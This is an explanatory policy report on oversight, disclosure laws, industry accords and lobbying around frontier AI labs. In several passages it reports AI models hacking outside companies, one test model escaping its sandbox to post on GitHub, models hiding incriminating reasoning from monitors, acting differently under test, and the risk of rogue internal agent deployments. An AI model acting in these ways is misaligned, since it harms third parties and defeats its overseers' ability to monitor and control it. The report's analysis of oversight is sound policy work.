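# Transparency and independent oversight of frontier AI labs' safety decisions and policy lobbying

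## What frontier labs decide and what outsiders can see

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Each lab judges for itself how dangerous a new model is and what to do about it, within limits that the law has only recently begun to set. The labs also lobby the lawmakers who set those limits. The debate over transparency and independent oversight is about how much outsiders should be able to see of the labs' safety decisions and lobbying, and whether any outsider should have the power to overrule a lab's safety decisions.

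### The three decisions

For any model that might be dangerous, a lab has to decide whether to continue training it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. Most labs have written a policy in advance for making these decisions, called a safety framework. It names the dangerous abilities the lab tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab must apply stated safeguards or make a stated decision. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found that nine contained conditions for halting a release and eight contained conditions for halting development. xAI's policy was one of the four without conditions for halting development.

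OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safety decisions to thresholds. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also commits to safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In Future of Life Institute's survey of company practices, *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI answered that it had no model at the Critical level. Less than a year later, it released a model at that level, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its makers intend and can block internal use.

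Labs sometimes pause or delay training. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its advanced frontier training paused while it established alignment benchmarks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. Labs can also limit who gets a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan to sell it generally.

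### One model from training to release

Suppose a lab starts training a model called Heron. The steps below are based on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their procedures. Other labs differ in the details.

During training, the lab periodically saves copies of Heron, and staff test them. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as how far Heron can help a novice through a laboratory protocol. Others look for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task. The tests produce many scores, transcripts of what Heron did, and notes by the experts who watched. The lab's researchers and safety staff see these results. An external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or examines safety work, sees some of them if the lab has invited it in.

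At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then uses the results to recommend the level and type of safeguards. At Anthropic, a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves the relevant decisions on development and deployment. The internal recommendation is the closest thing to a record of why the lab went ahead, and the public does not normally see it.

If the answer is yes, staff put Heron to work writing code, generating training data and running experiments. At this stage, called internal use, a risk report may cover Heron. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under its current policy. It covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff can use, and discusses security and monitoring as well as the models' abilities. It ends by assessing whether the benefits justify the risks.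 Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets out who writes, approves and reads the report. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its mission. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version. The public gets a version that marks each redaction. Whether the report covers Heron depends partly on Anthropic's judgement. It must cover a model in internal use if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, that significantly exceed those in earlier reports.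 Any model that Anthropic runs on large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

Regulators have begun to receive documents about internal use, under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice among others. When Heron is released, the lab publishes a system card describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards and their accompanying summaries can be frank. OpenAI, for example, disclosed at Astra's launch that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. But the lab still chooses which evidence readers see, and even members of Congress have had to ask for the rest. In August 2026, a group of them wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies, and noted that it had yet to release the relevant logs (Office of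 Rep. Casar, 2026).

### Why the published documents are not enough

Labs have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction. A description of how a lab guards against rogue employees could help one evade those safeguards, so *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends putting such material in a confidential annex for regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) adds that if a lab reveals it has shifted a large share of its computing power to internal use, its rivals may feel compelled to speed up their own research. It proposes that labs publish summaries and share the sensitive details with trusted third parties.

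Outside reviewers already see confidential material in some cases. When METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report, it saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a third party can examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. The need for secrecy therefore limits who can read the evidence, but it doesn't mean that only the company should read it.

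The company also gains from a favourable assessment, because it sells the model it is assessing and a finding of high risk can prevent a launch. Anthropic recognises this kind of conflict in its criteria for outside reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company and should have incentives that make them likely to be candid. Its own chief executive, who shares the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate, could hardly meet these criteria. Yet the policy requires outside review only if the Trust requests it, or if a report on a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree is heavily redacted. The Trust had made no such request for the August 2026 report, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

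Mowshowitz had expected little from these reports but changed his mind. The August report was 186 pages long and disclosed some alarming things that Anthropic did not have to reveal, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. This is evidence against the suspicion that labs publish only good news. But Mowshowitz praised the report on the presumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, and readers of the public version cannot check that.

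Test scores are the easiest thing to publish, but they are losing some of their value. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer register increases in its models' abilities, and the company said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of its newest model than in its assessments of earlier ones. Published scores become less useful to outsiders as assessments depend more on judgement and on records from training.

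### Use inside the company before release

Labs publish their best-known documents when they release a model, but they can begin using the model internally long before then. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues put the period of internal use at about six months for GPT-4. For GPT-5, they note that OpenAI disclosed only that METR had access for three weeks before launch, so the internal period may have been longer.

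A model used only inside a lab is safer in some respects than a public one, since strangers cannot misuse it, but staff often give it access to things no customer's copy can reach. These include the training systems, the safety tests, the company's code, and sometimes the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Some internal versions also lack the safety filters of the public product. If its goals were wrong, a model with that access could corrupt the training of its successors or the research meant to catch it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before release does nothing about misbehaviour during training or internal use. It compares AI models to dangerous pathogens, for which society demands strong security long before any deployment.

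The best outside evidence so far on the danger from AI agents inside frontier labs comes from a pilot in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed the possibility of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against countermeasures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. These findings do not amount to an emergency, but outsiders could not have worked them out from system cards.

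Rules have been slow to cover the risks of AI systems used inside labs. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) urged labs to extend their safety frameworks explicitly to internal use and to test models for scheming beforehand. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that legal obligations still apply mainly when a company releases a system externally.

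A model that never leaves the company is the hardest case for rules of that kind. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model more capable than the Mythos 5 model it was then using. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, and the company had no plans to release it. A system that required public documents only at launch would have produced none about Model 2. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, citing an Axios investigation, reported that in November staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

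### Why lobbying belongs to the same question

Several terms from American politics recur below. Registered lobbying is paid contact with lawmakers or officials that a company must report by law. Quarterly federal filings show roughly what the company spent and which bills or subjects it raised, but they need not show which side it took. A trade association is an organisation that companies in an industry fund to speak for them jointly, so it can take a position to lawmakers without attaching any one company's name to it. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could use it to displace the AI safety laws that California and New York have passed.

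Companies' safety decisions and their lobbying should be considered together because the companies help write the rules by which others judge them. Delaney and colleagues note that AI companies had extensive input into the EU's Code of Practice. The California and New York laws leave still more to the companies. Each requires a lab to describe how it manages risk and to follow that description, but sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a lab that promises less can comply more easily.

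Anthropic's policy explicitly links its safety decisions to its policy advocacy. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful lab paused while the others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic therefore does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but says it will try to advance them by example, through industry groups and through policy advocacy. If it justifies going ahead at a high level of industry-wide risk partly by pointing to its competitors, it must also describe in its risk report what it did to encourage regulation. On this reasoning, lobbying is part of the case for safety, because a lab that said it could not stop alone and then worked against a law that would stop everyone would have removed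 both its own restraint and the legal one.

### From voluntary promises to the disputes of 2026

The White House secured voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and from insiders. The commitments named no penalty for breaking them, and the promise of testing was tied to release. The main steps since then are these:

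- **September 2023:** Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and other labs followed with safety frameworks of their own.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.
- **2025:** California and New York passed laws requiring large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the EU issued its Code of Practice.
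- **Summer 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
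- **By October 2026:** Leading labs had signed a White House accord on independent auditors and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, on terms that Mowshowitz judged to fall short of Altman's promise.

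People hold three views on what should come next. Defenders of self-policing think the labs should set and enforce their own rules because they understand the models best and can change the rules fastest. Supporters of disclosure laws would leave the decisions with the labs but require them to publish their rules, follow them and report failures, or face penalties. Others think disclosure is too weak for the risks, and want independent auditors to check the labs' claims and governments to have the power to stop a model.

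## The case for letting companies police themselves

President Trump, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, all think AI companies should look after safety themselves. They trust the companies' speed and expertise, and argue that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. They don't claim that the technology is harmless. Leaders at Google DeepMind and OpenAI favour having the companies set common standards together, without waiting for legislation.

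### Speed, expertise and the race with China

Even people who want legislation concede that it is slow. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared people who ask regulators to act on AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* talking to Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello (Yoshino and Lemos, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, 2026). A company can rewrite a safety test in the same week that a new model makes it outdated. But it can loosen a rule just as quickly, so speed helps safety only when the company wants to be stricter.

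Huang regards safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He told a conference in September that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. In July, OpenAI disclosed a pause of this kind, prompted by an incident that no regulator was in a position to notice. During internal testing, an unreleased model had spent an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, the sealed environment that kept it off the open internet, and had used them to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI stopped deploying the model and built new safeguards, according to Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA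 for AI?*.

The federal government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was in poor shape that month. Its director resigned after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because of that person's past work for Anthropic. ETV Bharat reported that industry insiders also doubt CAISI has the expertise or money to examine the newest models. These are good reasons not to rely on CAISI as it stands, but Congress could pay for a better office. METR's pilot inside four labs also showed that outsiders can do useful assessments when companies give them access.

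Trump objects to each state having its own AI laws. "There must be only One Rulebook", he wrote in December 2025, in a post quoted by Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. He warned that the American lead would not last if fifty states were involved in rules and approvals. A lab that offers one model nationwide would have to satisfy every state's requirements or build to the strictest. That is a real burden, but a single strict federal law would remove it just as well as no law at all. The objection supports self-policing only if Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them.

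The China argument bears more directly on oversight. "Whoever wins AI wins", Trump has said, according to Business Standard. The American lead is also small. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a government review held up each American release for months, a Chinese lab could take the lead. The argument is much weaker against a duty to publish, which takes some staff time but need not delay a release.

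### Customers, lawsuits and the balance of power

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei urged the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg argued that AI labs already have enough incentive to build safely. He said customers will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, and companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", he wrote, in a post quoted by CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. He gave the example that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, to strengthen its security and had not asked its rivals to do the same. He also supported outside scrutiny if companies arrange it themselves. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a larger and more diverse set of them, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate,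 rejects industry slowdown calls*.

These incentives work best on faults that customers notice. A company whose agent buys the wrong plane ticket will lose business. But in the summer's break-in, Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer, and the model that did the damage was still being tested, so no buyer could have punished OpenAI by choosing another product. Liability protects third parties, but only after the harm, and only if someone can trace it to the company. The damages from a large enough disaster would also exceed what any company could pay. Meta's history suggests that the delay can be long. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, CNA noted, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. If the states were right, Meta left the design uncorrected for years while the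 apps remained popular with users.

Zuckerberg set out a deeper objection to central control in August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the main danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will hold all the power. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and repair the flaws first. On this view, restricting what individuals can do with AI would concentrate power and remove the checks that people place on one another.

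This is a serious argument against letting a government agency decide who may use advanced AI, but it depends on defenders gaining at least as much as attackers. Zuckerberg expects that in cybersecurity, but on biological and chemical weapons he calls for humility because there are few precedents. The argument also does not count against letting officials examine models. In the same essay, he proposes that labs share copies of new models with the government during training.

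### Voluntary access for the government

Trump has accepted some government testing, provided that companies volunteer for it. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed an order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one because he feared it could weaken America's technological edge. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation".

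The order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. Under the scheme, the government develops a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while a model is in development. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. These partners get the model early so they can secure critical infrastructure.

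The access period lasts at most thirty days, and a developer can decline to take part. The order gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming, and it expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. The scheme uses tests about hacking to define which models it covers, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it. The access period is also counted back from a planned release, so it would never begin for a model that a lab kept for its own staff, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

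The public cannot judge how well the scheme works, because the administration had not published the framework by 9 September. On that date, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but objected that a framework known only to the largest companies could put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and help the big ones capture their regulator.

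### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now wants the government to use for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

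The signatories committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways.
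2. An internal team checks that these controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

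The Accord reaches further into the companies than the 2023 White House commitments. It covers training as well as deployment, and it makes particular directors responsible for following up problems. It is weaker on disclosure, because the 2023 commitments included public reporting and the Accord does not require companies to publish anything. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and the company can keep the findings private.

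The Accord also sets no deadline for appointing an auditor or forming a committee, and no penalty for a company that does neither. As Business Standard notes, it establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. The lack of a common standard weakens the third layer most, because the auditor has to assess whether controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what those controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore approve a weak safeguard because it worked as designed. The board committee must see that problems are fixed, but the Accord gives it no explicit power to halt training or a launch.

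Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, a concession, since he had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards earlier that month.

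### A self-regulator for the whole industry

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had put forward a far more detailed plan for common standards in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokerages at their expense, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

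The AI body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models, and labs would at first volunteer those models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs, so that nobody could train a model specifically to pass them. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

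This plan starts as self-regulation and ends close to licensing, which helps explain its wide appeal. Nadella endorsed it, Musk called it a good starting point, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical reasons for starting with volunteers but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the system mandatory.

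FINRA's performance is a reason for caution about self-regulation, even with federal supervision and the power to fine. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labelled none in the first year and identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

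Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, and they did not expect to include Meta in the first round.

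| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for brokerages that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, then compulsory for US deployment | Membership rules undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines and expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |

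*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* (Hindustan Times).

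A joint slowdown would probably need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei has asked for permission to coordinate one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations.

### What real independence would require

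Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who recalled Amodei's Treebeard comparison, are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post. They agree that law is too slow to work alone. But they think self-governance works only if the company gives up some control, and in July they described what that would require.

An oversight body must be able to make binding decisions, choose its own members and rely on funding that the company cannot withdraw. Its members should serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. It must judge the company against standards that the company cannot change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law. It should publish its decisions with reasons, and the company should respond in public. Yoshino and Lemos apply this test to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They credit it with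 appointing a majority of the company's directors, but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms and shareholders can override it.

The Accord, which came two months later, falls well short of these conditions. Its board committee is supposed to be independent, but the text doesn't protect the members' tenure or the auditor's fee, and the standards are still the company's own. Meta has promised something closer to these conditions for its AI releases. Its independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), but reviewing a release is a weaker power than blocking it.

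The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether Meta must leave a post up or take it down. By its own count, Meta has also adopted about three-quarters of the board's 300-plus recommendations in whole or in part. A company can evidently accept binding outside decisions. But restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while holding back a frontier model could cost a lab billions of dollars and weaken its competitive position. A lab would have much stronger reasons to resist a ruling against release, or to avoid creating a body that could make one.

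## The case for legal duties to disclose

A disclosure law holds labs accountable for their published rules but still lets them decide what to train and release. Supporters think this is about the right amount of law for now, because nobody yet knows which safeguards work well enough to be made compulsory.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say legislators face an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The proposed answer is to let companies design their own safeguards, make them disclose the evidence for those safeguards, and have public officials check their claims. A group of experts convened by California's governor recommended this approach in 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener then expanded his bill, SB 53, to follow it (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency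 Measure*, 2025).

### How publication could change what companies do

A lab that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own published framework also risks a fine. It can also be fined for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. If a lab promised to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons, then skipped the tests to meet a launch date, California's attorney general could sue. The lab could drop the promise for its next model, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

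Publication also lets people compare companies. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature said that some developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. The law therefore lists ten subjects that every large developer's framework must address, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. A customer or journalist can then see that one lab has made a commitment that another has left out. But SB 53 does not prescribe specific tests or a common format, so the labs' results are harder to compare than their commitments.

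Third, disclosure provides evidence for later laws. If officials learned that several labs had suffered the same kind of containment failure, they could propose a specific rule to prevent it. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will combine and anonymise the incidents, so legislators may be able to use it to find a common problem, but customers will not be able to use it to identify which lab to avoid.

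### What California, New York and the EU require

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines do not apply to them.

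The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

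SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" but defines the term narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an AI agent broke into another company and did $10 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer would usually have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

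New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to AI Law Wiki.

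New York may still end up with stricter supervision than California. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. The office might, for instance, require a standard format that made the labs' reports easier to compare. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can write rules for only one purpose, to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both states' laws with a third disclosure-based law, passed in Illinois.

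The EU gives its regulator more information than it gives the public. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it meets those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

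A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report covers the company's risk assessment and safeguards, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It also covers any external evaluations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public may see only a summary.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: Safety and Security chapter |
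|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on definitions close to California's | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **What they publish** | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | The same | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
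| **What goes to the authority** | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments, both exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports and a filing that identifies the business | The full framework, Model Reports and incident reports |
| **Internal use** | The framework must address it; a risk summary goes to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The framework must address it | Risk assessment continues through the model's life, but the Model Report is due before a market launch |
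| **Incident deadlines** | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for missing filings | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
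| **Start and enforcement** | In force since January 2026; the state's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026 |

For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A $1 million fine would hardly influence a decision about a launch worth billions, although a public finding that a lab had lied might. The EU also tries to make reporting less frightening. The European Commission does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

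California's most prominent case against a frontier lab has not tested SB 53's penalties. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The unfair-competition claim carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation per defendant. But Bonta is also seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices and make OpenAI surrender any profits from them, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

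### How OpenAI turned its policy into a legal filing

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework it maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI also still uses its older *Preparedness Framework*, with its "High" and "Critical" thresholds. It describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

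The new document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers of ability for each of these except manipulation. The top cyber tier describes much the same hacking ability that GPT-6 Astra has. As under the older policy, OpenAI commits to holding back a model whose remaining risk is too high. The company calls its work on manipulation exploratory and says most of its loss-of-control tiers may change substantially.

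The filing also makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in California and another, based in Ireland, responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year, present material changes to two boards or their committees, and publish the changes with reasons within 30 days. These are modest gains, but they make it harder for the company to weaken its rules quietly.

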